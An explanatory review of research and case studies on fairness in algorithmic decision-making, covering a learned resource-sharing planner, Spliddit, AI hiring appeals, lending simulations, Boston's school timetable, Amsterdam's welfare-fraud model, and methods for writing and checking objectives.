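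Researchers distinguish these concepts differently. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), a study with participants from the microlending organisation Kiva, defines procedural justice as the consistency, transparency, perceived legitimacy and autonomy of a decision process, which makes legitimacy part of procedure. Separating legitimacy from procedure is useful because improving the procedure does not address the objection of someone who rejects the policy altogether.

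### A learned planner and a simpler rule

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, compared a learned policy with simpler rules in an online game for groups of four. The players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, a software planner divides the pool among them, and each player keeps part of their share and returns the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, but the pool cannot exceed 200. Players are paid according to how much they keep, called the surplus. The pool stays the same size if everybody returns about 71 per cent of each share, since 0.71 × 1.4 is about 1. Any player can earn more in the short run by returning less.

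The handwritten rules mix equal and proportional shares. In round $t$, player $i$ receives

$$e_{i,t}=w\,\frac{R_t}{4}+(1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

where $R_t$ is the size of the pool and $c_{i,t-1}$ is what the player returned in the previous round. With $w=1$ the shares are equal, and with $w=0$ they are proportional to what each player returned. In an example from the study's instructions, each player receives 50 units and the four return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The pool falls to 42 × 1.4 = 58.8.

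| Player | Returned | Next share, equal rule | Next share, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 14.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 14.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 14.7 | 39.2 |

Players 2 and 3 do as well as player 4 under the equal rule, so nobody has much reason to return anything. The proportional rule gives players 2 and 3 nothing, so they have nothing to return and never receive anything again.

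The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each rule. Koster and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone ends up with the same amount and rises towards 1 as one person's share approaches the whole.

| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5%, always with all four players | About 0.1 |
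| Half equal, half proportional | 30%, always with all four players | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60%, never with all four players | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65%, just over half of them with all four players | Just over 0.2 |

Inequality was low under the equal rule because the pool usually collapsed and left nobody with much. The proportional rule kept more games going, but often with a single player left.

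Koster and colleagues trained the learned planner to maximize the players' total surplus, with no fairness requirement, using neural networks that imitated people from earlier games. With real players, it produced about two and a half times the surplus of the proportional rule. When players returned too little, it typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then drew them back with a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was large.

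Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that reproduces this last behavior. It uses the same formula but sets $w=(R_t/200)^{22}$. When the pool is full, $w$ is 1 and every player gets an equal share, including those who had dropped out. $w$ falls to 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180, and well below that the shares are almost purely proportional.

In a second experiment, the simple rule and the learned planner produced similar surpluses, but the simple rule produced less inequality. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on more data and ran a third experiment, with 80 groups under each policy. The retrained planner produced a slightly higher surplus than the simple rule, again with more inequality. After playing, participants rated the policy they had played under on eight statements, using a five-point scale. The simple rule scored higher for fairness, ease of understanding,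 encouraging cooperation, and players' willingness to play with it again. Koster and colleagues call the preference unequivocal, but give its size only in a chart.

In the third experiment, the policy that did better on the stated objective was less popular. It is less clear why, because the two policies differed in several ways. Players under the simple rule read how it would adjust to the size of the pool, while those under the learned planner read only that it aimed to make everybody as much money as possible, a description that Koster and colleagues kept deliberately vague. The simple rule was also more equal. Giving some players the simple rule without its explanation would have helped separate these causes.

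A different objective might close part of the gap. The study's preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), describes simulations that add a penalty for inequality to the planner's objective. Heavier penalties reduced both inequality and surplus, but no human players rated the resulting planners. In an earlier game, the same team had trained a planner to maximise players' votes.

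Experience might also affect what people accept. In a fourth experiment, groups played three consecutive games, and their surplus grew from the first to the third under the learned planner but shrank under the proportional rule. Players did not answer the questionnaire in that experiment, so we don't know whether they also came to like the planner more. All the participants came from Britain and the United States, and the game is far simpler than a lending or welfare system.

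The failures of the two extreme rules seem to extend beyond groups of four. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated large networks of overlapping pools. Equal shares reduced cooperation to nearly zero. Proportional shares kept it at about half, but with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A learned planner again did better on both measures, and simpler rules again came close to it. Because the players were simulated, these results don't show whether people like the rules.

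### Divisions with a proof of fairness

Spliddit is a website that divides rent, chores and goods using algorithms that economists and computer scientists have proved fair. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, asked 55 people in small groups to use it and then rate the fairness of the results from 1 to 7. The average ratings were close to 5, or "somewhat fair", but 30 per cent of people rated their own result 4 or lower, and 36 per cent rated the group's result that low. Lee and Baykal count these ratings as less than fair, although 4 is the midpoint of the scale.

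Much of the disagreement was about what to equalise. For chores, the algorithm is meant to make people's workloads feel equal to them. Suppose Ann and Ben have five dinners to cook and five loads of dishes to wash. Ann dislikes cooking three times as much as washing up, and Ben dislikes them equally. If Ann washes all the dishes and cooks once while Ben cooks four times, each bears 40 per cent of the total burden as they see it, but Ann does six jobs and Ben does four. One participant who came out ahead called the result nice but not fair, and about two-thirds of participants considered an even split of the visible amounts essential to fairness, even when everybody's preferences had been satisfied.

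Other complaints concerned the algorithms' assumptions that users want as much as possible for themselves and report their preferences accurately. A proof based on these assumptions does not cover people who violate them. Some participants wanted to give way to a person who cared more or had less money, but the website offered no way to do so. Others exaggerated, or struggled to express a dislike of dusting as a number, and these errors affected everyone's share.

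In a second study, 103 people divided real chores in a kitchen laboratory, either with the Spliddit algorithm or by talking for up to ten minutes. On average, those who talked rated both their own share and the group's division 6.0, while those who used the algorithm rated them 4.76 and 4.0. Participants explained that they had agreed to their tasks and could see that the others had too. One who got a hard job called it fair because they had taken it voluntarily.

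Participants who said they tended to lead groups rated the group's division much fairer after a discussion than when an algorithm was used, while those with little influence rated the two methods about the same. Some people in the earlier study had valued the algorithm because it was impartial or spared them an awkward conversation. Because the two methods can lead to different divisions, the ratings reflect judgements of both the procedure and the outcome.

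In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) followed this up by adding explanations and a chance to change the result. Explaining the algorithm's fairness guarantees did not by itself raise perceived fairness. Showing people how their inputs led to the outcome raised it for some and lowered it for others. Letting the group adjust the division together consistently raised it.

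### Which fairness rules people endorse

People choosing among formal definitions of fairness often do not choose the ones that developers use most. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people without AI expertise chose fairness measures for a credit decision. They chose counterfactual fairness most often (31 times), which requires that the decision would have been the same had the applicant belonged to another group. They chose a measure of their own design 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. AI experts often use demographic parity, which is easy to calculate and common in legal work.

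The rule people prefer also varies with the decision. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people wanted loan decisions to reflect each applicant's chance of repaying. For predictions of child maltreatment, people preferred algorithms that equalise both true positive and false positive rates.

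People's beliefs about the cause of a gap matter as well. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, gave 85 people a scenario about a system that predicts cancer in two racial groups. In one version, a model trained only on group A is 88 per cent accurate and a model trained only on group B is 78 per cent accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible systems:

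| System | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Gap preserved | 88% | 78% |

Participants preferred equal accuracy when they saw no difference between the separate models or had no information about them. When they saw a difference, they tended to judge the system that preserved it as fairer. Preserving the difference leaves group B worse off than equal accuracy at the higher level would, and it doesn't benefit group A. Participants may have taken the difference as a sign that cancer is harder to detect in group B, and thought it wrong to expect equal results.

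The effect of unequal training data is less clear. The paper's abstract reports more support for preserving a gap when it fits an imbalance in the data, but its introduction reports less support when people blamed biased or imbalanced data collection. Tong and colleagues recruited participants through a computer science department, student residences and data science groups, so their sample is a poor guide to what patients think.

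### Human decisions, appeals and explanations

Measures of group fairness leave out features of a decision process that people care about. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems' features varied at random, so Wang and colleagues could estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a system.

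| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision instead of the AI | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can ask a human to look again | 15.6 |
| Applicants can choose a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
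| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The bias audit, the item on this list closest to a fairness requirement, had the smallest effect. This may understate how much job seekers care about bias, because they were choosing a system for themselves and the descriptions mentioned an audit without giving its result. Even so, a lender or employer that perfects its group statistics may overlook what applicants want most.

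Wang and colleagues also tested whether people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes. If so, an appeal should be worth more when mistakes are common. An appeal that reverses half of all wrongful rejections would correct 5 rejections per 100 qualified applicants at a 10 per cent error rate and 15 at a 30 per cent rate. But the appeal, the audit and the choice of a human evaluation each added about the same value at every error rate. The value of a human decision did not clearly rise with the error rate either, though the evidence that it stayed constant was weaker.

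People therefore seem to value a right of appeal partly for its own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect. The experiment cannot rule out the simpler explanation that respondents did not work out how many mistakes an appeal would fix. The lowest error rate was 10 per cent, so the result may not hold for a system that almost never errs.

Explanations have had mixed effects on perceived fairness. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which clear, individual reasons made decisions seem fairer and narrowed the gap between human and automated decisions. The Spliddit follow-up found that explanations could also lower perceived fairness, possibly because they show people what they dislike about a decision. If so, lower approval may mean that people understood the decision better.

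### Applicants who leave

People who find a lender unfair may stop applying, which can make the lender look fairer. Suppose 100 people in each group would repay, and the lender accepts 80 in group A and 50 in group B. The true positive rates differ by 30 percentage points. If everyone it refused stops applying and it accepts the same people again next year, both rates rise to 100 per cent and the gap disappears, even though no additional people receive loans.

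Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated this kind of survivorship bias in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, using a population of 1,000 applicants over five rounds. Each applicant knows ten others, eight of them from the same group. A refused applicant leaves if they could have repaid and the lender also refused them in the previous round, or if, among the people they know, the lender is refusing a larger share of their own group than of the other group.

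Dankloff and colleagues compared a lender with no fairness requirement with lenders that had to meet demographic parity, equal opportunity or a causal requirement. The causal requirement is that an applicant's chance of approval at a future date must not depend on group. These were the results in the fifth round:

| Lender's requirement | Applicants still in the system | Gap between groups in share remaining | Long-term unfairness (0 is fair) | Accuracy |
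|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 14.0 points | 0.244 | 73.4% |
| Demographic parity | 18.0% | 2.8 points | 0.610 | 68.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 22.4% | 3.6 points | 0.329 | 69.0% |
| Causal | 24.2% | 1.6 points | 0.053 | 68.3% |

When the lender had no fairness requirement, about 22 per cent of the advantaged group remained but only about 8 per cent of the disadvantaged group. When Dankloff and colleagues kept everybody in the population, the same lender scored worse on long-term unfairness, so part of its apparent fairness came from driving people away. Under demographic parity, the advantaged group left faster instead, and the lender scored worst on long-term unfairness.

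The causal requirement did best on both participation and long-term unfairness. Its unfairness score is low partly because Dankloff and colleagues took the requirement and the score from the same earlier work. The simulation also removes anyone whom the lender correctly refuses as unable to repay, so the low numbers of remaining applicants don't measure protest.

The rule for leaving is an assumption that was not tested on real borrowers. Many people cannot leave a system they consider unfair, either because no other lender will accept them or because the state is the only provider, as with welfare. A lender that measures acceptance by counting departures would therefore miss objections from the people with the fewest alternatives.

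### Boston's school timetable

In December 2017, Boston's school authorities adopted bus routes and school hours that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had helped to design with an optimisation algorithm. The plan was meant to let teenagers sleep later, which research links to better learning. The share of pupils in grades 7 to 12 starting at 8 a.m. or later would have risen from 27 to over 94 per cent (Associated Press, 2017). To keep bus costs down, many younger children would have had to start earlier. The plan changed the hours of 105 of the city's 125 schools, and some primary pupils would have started at 7:15 a.m. (WBUR, 2017). The superintendent, Tommy Chang, said the aim was to make the most equitable decisions for the whole system.

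Parents protested at once. Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* reports that many families faced start times two hours earlier, and that the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, expected the changes to harm families of colour disproportionately. Children who started earlier would also have finished earlier, so their parents would have had to pay for more after-school care, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017). Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December, writing that it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

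The designers had consulted about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff. *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, an article from the operations research society INFORMS, explains that the algorithm balanced several criteria drawn from community feedback. But The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) points out that the consultation did not make clear how the new hours would change pupils' schedules, and gave families no chance to try out the model. People had approved of criteria such as later starts for teenagers before they saw how these would affect them.

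Judging by the complaints, the plan gave too little weight to the disruption to each household. Two timetables can have the same share of late starts and the same number of buses, even if one moves most schools by 15 minutes and the other moves some by two hours. The difference would be large for a family that has arranged jobs and childcare around the current hours.

The protest is still an imperfect measure of what people in Boston wanted. Metro describes the protesters as mainly parents of primary pupils, who stood to lose a great deal. Teenagers who would have slept longer had less reason to protest. Withdrawing the plan also left most older pupils with start times before 8 a.m.

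### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried much harder to satisfy a fairness requirement. Its model, Smart Check, selected which welfare applications to investigate, as caseworkers had done before. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding a larger proportion of applications with errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The model used 15 characteristics of each application, left out gender, nationality and age, and learned from 3,400 past investigations.

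The city's fairness standard required the burden of wrongful investigations to fall equally on different groups. The first version of the model failed because it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases during training, and in tests it became equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

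The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, had already rejected the project. Its objections led the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also called the system disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

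Treating groups equally would not answer this complaint. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model flags 24 of these and 50 of the 970 honest ones. About two-thirds of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, but it fully meets the city's requirement if it wrongly flags honest applicants at the same rate in every group. Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, so a larger share of its flags might have been useful than in this example. But the council's question was whether to profile applicants at all, and comparing groups cannot settle that.

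The city piloted Smart Check on real applications despite the council's rejection. In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city promised to determine afterwards whether the new way of working was better for the people of Amsterdam. The Pulitzer Center reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system. It did so because Smart Check failed to meet the city's own standards. Had the model passed the pilot, it might well be in use today despite the objections of the people it was checking.

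### Acceptance and justice

A critic could grant this evidence and still deny that it matters, because people accept unfair arrangements and reject fair ones. Suppose group A makes up 80 per cent of voters, and the options give A and the other group average benefits of (10, 2), (7, 4) or (5, 5). If everybody votes for their own benefit, (10, 2) wins easily. Rejection can be just as misleading. The city of Jackson closed its public pools rather than desegregate them, but its refusal was not evidence that desegregation was unfair.

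Requiring informed acceptance from the people affected, as well as from the wider public, partly answers this objection. Group B could then refuse (10, 2), however large the majority for it. But group A could also refuse to give up an unjust advantage. Somebody has to decide which refusals count, and surveys of acceptance can't supply the view about justice needed to do so.

Better information has limits too. Participants in the cancer study accepted a gap when they believed it reflected a real difference between groups. Correcting that belief when it is mistaken might change their minds, but it would not sway someone who understands the facts and thinks one group deserves less.

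The findings on procedure strengthen the critic's case. If people value an appeal regardless of how many mistakes there are to correct, a company could make its system more acceptable by offering appeals that hardly ever succeed, and that acceptance would be weak evidence that its decisions are right. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged a process fairer when they could speak, even if the decision had already been made.

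Acceptance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for justice, but objections can still be evidence about a policy. Boston's parents pointed to childcare costs and two-hour shifts, which officials could check and add to the objective. An objection that rests only on another group's lower status gives designers nothing to add. Sorting objections this way lets designers find mistakes in the specification without treating objections as votes on what is just.

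Any such judgement should cover the existing arrangement as well as the proposed one. When Amsterdam tested its caseworkers for bias, it found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Welfare recipients could object to Smart Check before it was used, but the city discovered the caseworkers' pattern of errors only because it was building that model to replace them.

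## Ways of writing and checking the objective

Several methods could reveal problems like those in Boston and Amsterdam while a specification is still easy to change. A designer could use them in roughly this order: ask people what the policy should aim for, record the choices, turn the aims into a reward, simulate the policy, and compare it with alternatives.

### Asking people what to optimise

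Volunteers for the nonprofit 412 Food Rescue drive donated food to organisations that can use it. The choice of recipient also determines how far the volunteer drives. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent designing a matching algorithm with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff.

Each participant built a model that ranks possible recipients as the participant would. For each donation, the Borda rule counts the models' rankings as votes and gives more points for a higher rank. With three possible recipients, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. The votes in this table are invented.

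| | Nearest organisation | Longest without a donation | Poorest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three volunteers' models | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of two recipients' models | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The organisation that has gone longest without a donation wins, although most of the models rank the nearest one first. If six volunteers had taken part instead of three, the nearest organisation would have won by 12 points to 10. Whoever recruits the participants, or decides how much each group's votes count, can therefore change which organisation wins even if the algorithm stays the same.

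When tested on records of past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Participants trusted it and considered it fair. They had chosen what the algorithm should aim for, unlike the users of Spliddit, who had to accept its designers' idea of fairness. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' own decisions. But the records can't show whether volunteers would keep driving if long trips became common. Lee and colleagues also warn that the way the models are built may influence the beliefs people express.

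The people who eat the food are not a separate group among the four, so others have to speak for them. A lender has a similar problem, since it can reach its borrowers more easily than the applicants it refused, and people who never applied are even harder to reach. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, argue that top-down governance of new technologies often leaves marginalised communities with little power to address harms until after they occur. They look for remedies in Detroit's food sovereignty movement.

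People invited to take part may also have very little power. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that participatory projects vary widely and lack shared principles, so calling a project participatory does not show how much influence the participants had. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing. A lender could reduce this risk by stating beforehand which parts of the specification participants can change. For instance, participants might set the lowest acceptable approval rate for reliable applicants but have no say over interest rates.

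### Recording the choices

Lee and colleagues observe that even people who fully agree on a principle tend to disagree about the measures, thresholds and trade-offs needed to put it into an algorithm. Someone has to settle these details, and the reasons for their choices may be forgotten within a few years. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes recording such choices in a reward report, which describes what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, what they expect to happen, and what evidence would challenge their assumptions.

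*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed writing these reports before a system goes into use. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to keep updating them afterwards, because a system can change the conditions it was designed for. They argue model cards, which describe a trained model at one point in time, are not enough for this purpose. The objective needs its own record because identical predictions can lead to different actions. For example, two route planners with the same traffic model can suggest different roads if one minimises travel time and the other fuel use.

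In its report, a lender might state its assumption that refusing an applicant leaves their credit score unchanged. It might add that it will reconsider if refused applicants who return within a year have lost more than 20 points on average. This assumption belongs in the report because changing it can reverse the conclusion about demographic parity, as an earlier example showed.

The evidence for reward reports consists of worked examples, including reports on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing system MuZero and a traffic-control project. These show that people can write such reports for very different systems, but they don't show whether the reports lead to better decisions. A report also covers only the assumptions that somebody noticed, and a company can ignore the warning signs it wrote down.

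### Turning a request into a reward

A language model can now write a reward function in code from a plain-language request. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) tested this on data from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends mothers weekly voice messages about health. Health workers can phone only some of the women each week to encourage them to keep listening. The simulations ran for 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week available for 2,100 women.

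The model of the programme gives each woman a state $s$, which is 1 if she is engaged with the messages and 0 if she is not. By default, the reward is $s$. The planner estimates how much reward a call to each woman would add over time, and calls the women with the highest estimates. Giving some women's engagement more weight in the reward therefore changes who gets a call.

Suppose a health worker asks the system to prioritise low-income women and older women. Let $L$ be 1 for a woman with a low income and $O$ be 1 for an older woman, with both 0 otherwise. Two possible rewards are

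$$R_1=s\,L\,O\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_2=s\,L+s\,O$$

$R_1$ counts only women who are both older and poor, so calling a poor young woman adds nothing to the objective. $R_2$ counts women in either group and gives double weight to those in both. The health worker's request could be read either way.

Even an unambiguous request can affect people it does not mention. When Verma and colleagues asked an existing system to prioritise women with low incomes, those women's engagement rose, but highly educated women's engagement fell. The number of calls was fixed, and education is correlated with income. As an invented example, suppose that 10 per cent of low-income women and 50 per cent of the others are highly educated. If 20 calls are split evenly between the two income groups, highly educated women can expect 1 + 5 = 6 calls. If the low-income group gets 16 calls, highly educated women can expect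 1.6 + 2 = 3.6.

In that existing system, the language model both wrote the candidate rewards and chose among them. It sometimes chose a reward that strongly favoured one of two priority groups, and sometimes one that was worse for both groups than another candidate. Verma and colleagues split the task in two:

1. The generator, a language model, writes four candidate rewards. The system simulates the policy that each would produce, and the language model picks the best as a starting point for the next four. After five rounds there are 20 candidates.
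2. The adjudicator scores every candidate on each part of the request, normally by simulation. It then applies a welfare function that the user has chosen, such as the sum, product or minimum of the scores, and selects the candidate with the highest result.

In the same request, the user can also ask the system not to change how benefits are distributed across another feature, such as education level. The adjudicator measures violations by the earth mover's distance, which reflects how much benefit has moved between levels and how far. The results below come from the ARMMAN-based simulations, with the sum as the welfare function.

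| Who chooses the reward | What the request includes | Total change for the priority groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Priorities only | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model | Priorities and protection of other features | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Adjudicator | Priorities only | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Adjudicator | Priorities and protection of other features | +15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the language model to avoid side effects eliminated the gain for the priority groups and barely reduced the shift. When the request included the protection, the adjudicator cut the shift by about two-thirds. Without it, the adjudicator caused as much unintended change as the language model.

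The success is partly built in, because the last column uses the same distance that the adjudicator tries to keep small. The increase in the priority groups' gain from 13.1 to 15.4 per cent is hard to explain, since adding a goal should normally make the first one harder to reach. The difference is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The simulation used artificial effects for the calls, because real calls were too rare to estimate their effects well.

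Verma and colleagues prove that inaccurate scores cause only limited damage. If every score is between 90 and 111 per cent of its true value, the chosen reward achieves at least 81 per cent of the welfare of the best candidate. However, the guarantee covers only the candidates in the pool and the goals in the request. The data recorded income, education and age, so the system could not protect women who spoke a minority language or lived far from a clinic.

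Reading the code is a poor substitute for simulating the policy. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that nobody can judge a reward apart from the policy it leads to. They trained a language model on noisy comparisons between rewards for the same health programme, then asked for priority for young and elderly women. It wrote

$$s+3\times\text{(young or elderly)}+2\times\text{(low education)}+1\times\text{(low income)}$$

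Nobody had mentioned education or income. A middle-aged woman with little schooling and a low income gets a bonus of 3, the same as a well-educated, well-off young woman. A more cautious training method removed the income term but kept the education term.

As printed, the formula would not give priority to anyone. It adds the bonuses whether or not a woman is engaged, so calling her can't increase them, and the planner would make the same calls as under the default reward. Multiplying the bonuses by $s$ would fix this, and the published version may be abbreviated, but a reader could easily take the 3 as proof that the formula prioritizes young women.

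### Simulating many futures

A simulation based on one set of assumptions can be misleading if they are wrong. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that varies the assumptions systematically. The designer supplies a fairness measure, a model of how decisions change the population, and the design options, such as different lending rules. Uncertain quantities in the model become parameters with a range of possible values. For every combination of design options and parameter values, the tool runs random simulations until its estimate of average long-term unfairness is precise to within about 5 per cent.

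In the lending case, She and colleagues measured long-term unfairness as the largest increase in the gap in acceptance rates between white and Black applicants:

$$\max_t\Delta_t-\Delta_1$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the gap at step $t$. They varied the lending rule, the cost of a default to the bank, the points a borrower gains by repaying, the points lost by defaulting, and how strongly scores respond overall. This gave 768 combinations and 6,844 simulated histories. On average, the gap grew by 3.2 percentage points between the first step and the last, and in about 17 per cent of the combinations it grew by at least 10.

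A regression then estimated how much of the variation in unfairness each factor explains, alone or in combination with another.

| Factor | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Lending rule (maximum profit or equal opportunity) | 76.5% |
| Cost of a default to the bank | 8.7% |
| Lending rule combined with that cost | 8.7% |
| Points a borrower loses by defaulting | 1.4% |
| Lending rule combined with those points | 1.4% |

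The other ten factors and combinations hardly mattered. Within the ranges tested, a designer would do better to think hard about the lending rule than to refine the estimate of how many points a repaid loan adds. In another case, on predictive policing, the most important factor was the rate at which police discover crimes outside the predicted hotspots. Designers of the prediction model don't control that rate, but they can monitor it.

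The finding that profit maximisation is the fairer lending rule depends on how She and colleagues measured unfairness. Their formula counts only the increase in the gap. If one lender starts with a gap of 30 points that grows to 31, and another starts at 5 and grows to 12, the first scores 1 and the second scores 7, although the second lender's gap is always much smaller. A designer should therefore also look at the size of the gap.

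The tool also can't rank a factor left out of its inputs. The five parameters, for example, didn't include how much a refusal by itself lowers an applicant's score. Narrow ranges cause a similar problem, because a quantity that hardly varies in the simulations can't explain much of the result.

She and colleagues did not check the simulations against real outcomes. They found that their conclusions match those of earlier models, including one by Liu and colleagues. But they took parts of their own model from the same work, so this agreement is weak evidence about real borrowers.

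The number of combinations grows quickly with every new parameter, so the tool can test a small selection in which every pair of parameter values occurs at least once. For lending, 33 combinations produced a similar ranking in 6 minutes instead of 2.3 hours. That is fast enough that a lender could add the effect of refusals and run the analysis again.

### Offering a choice of policies

Designers can offer people finished policies to choose from instead of asking them to set a weight. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* does this by training one neural network on many simulated runs to learn which decisions led to which results. A user can then request a particular combination of performance and fairness. The method keeps only policies that no other policy beats on every goal.

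In the hiring experiment, the network built a team of 100 from simulated applicants based on Belgian population statistics. The three goals were performance, demographic parity between men and women, and individual fairness, which requires that applicants who are similar apart from features such as gender and nationality have similar chances. All the fairness scores are zero or negative, and zero is best. The first policy below was trained for performance alone, and the others for all three goals.

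| Policy | Performance (best found about 46.5) | Demographic parity score | Individual fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 46.5 | −1.1 | −135 |
| Three goals, higher performance | 25.7 | −1.3 | −77 |
| Three goals, balanced | 17.6 | −0.5 | −51 |
| Three goals, higher individual fairness | 6.4 | −3.7 | −32 |

The performance-only policy already treated men and women almost equally as groups, so the remaining choice was between performance and individual fairness. The loss of performance in these figures is large, although the abstract of *FAReL* describes it as minor. In the main hiring experiment, even the best performer among the listed policies trained for several goals scored more than a third below the maximum. It is useful to see this before deployment, because an employer that had simply asked for individual fairness might not have known how much performance it would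 lose.

Policies trained for either of two formal versions of individual fairness also did badly on the other. One version compares the chances of all pairs of applicants, while the other checks whether each applicant gets the same decision as the five most similar ones. In a second experiment, on detecting card fraud, the result for individual fairness even depended on the formula used to measure how similar two transactions were.

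Some policies in the set look fair only because they make no distinctions. In hiring runs with a reward biased towards men, several score exactly zero on demographic parity, equal opportunity and agreement with similar applicants. Each of these policies also has the same score for equal accuracy as for equal precision, where precision is the share of those hired who were qualified. This pattern fits a policy that hires every applicant, since accuracy and precision are equal when nobody is refused. These policies performed far below the maximum. Such a policy would look excellent on a chart of fairness scores, so people choosing from the set also need to see what each policy does.

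People choosing a policy might prefer one they can understand to one that is slightly better. Designers can look for a short rule that imitates a learned policy, as Koster and colleagues did in the resource game, and include it among the options. What the designers decided to calculate still limits the choice. In FAReL, for example, they must fix the fairness goals and the number of past decisions each score covers before training.

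### A review of the lending specification

Suppose a bank plans to maximise its profit over ten years and keep the gap between two groups' true positive rates below 5 percentage points. It assumes that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. Before using the policy, the bank could ask these questions.

| Part of the specification | Question | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Whose losses does profit leave out? | Count the harm that a default does to the borrower |
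| Fairness measure | Can both groups do worse and still pass? | Require a true positive rate of at least 60% in each group |
| Data | How will the bank know who would have repaid? | Lend to a random sample of the people it would refuse |
| Model of the world | Which assumption could change the choice of policy? | Simulate refusals that cost 0, 25 and 50 points |
| Horizon | Do the people who lose early also gain later? | Apply the 60% minimum every year |
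| Trade-off | How much profit buys how much fairness, and who agreed to that? | Show several policies to borrowers and refused applicants |

If the bank cares about where the groups end up, it can specify that final state directly, as Rateike and colleagues do. The yearly minimum would then protect people until the groups reach that state.

The bank should also decide in advance which results would make it rewrite the specification, since it is easy to explain away an unwelcome number after seeing it. These first-year results are invented.

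| What the bank observes | Before, or as assumed | After one year | Rewrite if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rates | 20 points | 3 points | Above 5 points |
| True positive rate, group A | 80% | 66% | Below 60%, or down by more than 5 points |
| True positive rate, group B | 60% | 63% | Below 60%, or down by more than 5 points |
| Refused applicants who reapply, group A | 40% | 39% | Down by more than 10 points |
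| Refused applicants who reapply, group B | 40% | 24% | Down by more than 10 points |
| Average score change after a refusal | 0 points | −30 points | More than 20 points from the assumption |

The policy meets its fairness requirement and the 60 per cent minimum, but three of the results are reasons to rewrite the objective. The gap narrowed mostly because reliable applicants in group A lost access to loans. If the bank had to ration its money, some of that loss may have been unavoidable. Otherwise this is largely levelling down, and the bank could replace the limit on the gap with a welfare function that gives more weight to the worse-off group.

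Fewer refused applicants from group B are coming back. They may have found credit elsewhere or given up on the bank, and the bank can only find out which by asking them. The fall in scores after a refusal means the model of the world was wrong. The bank should correct the model and search for a policy again, because the current policy may no longer be the best even for profit.

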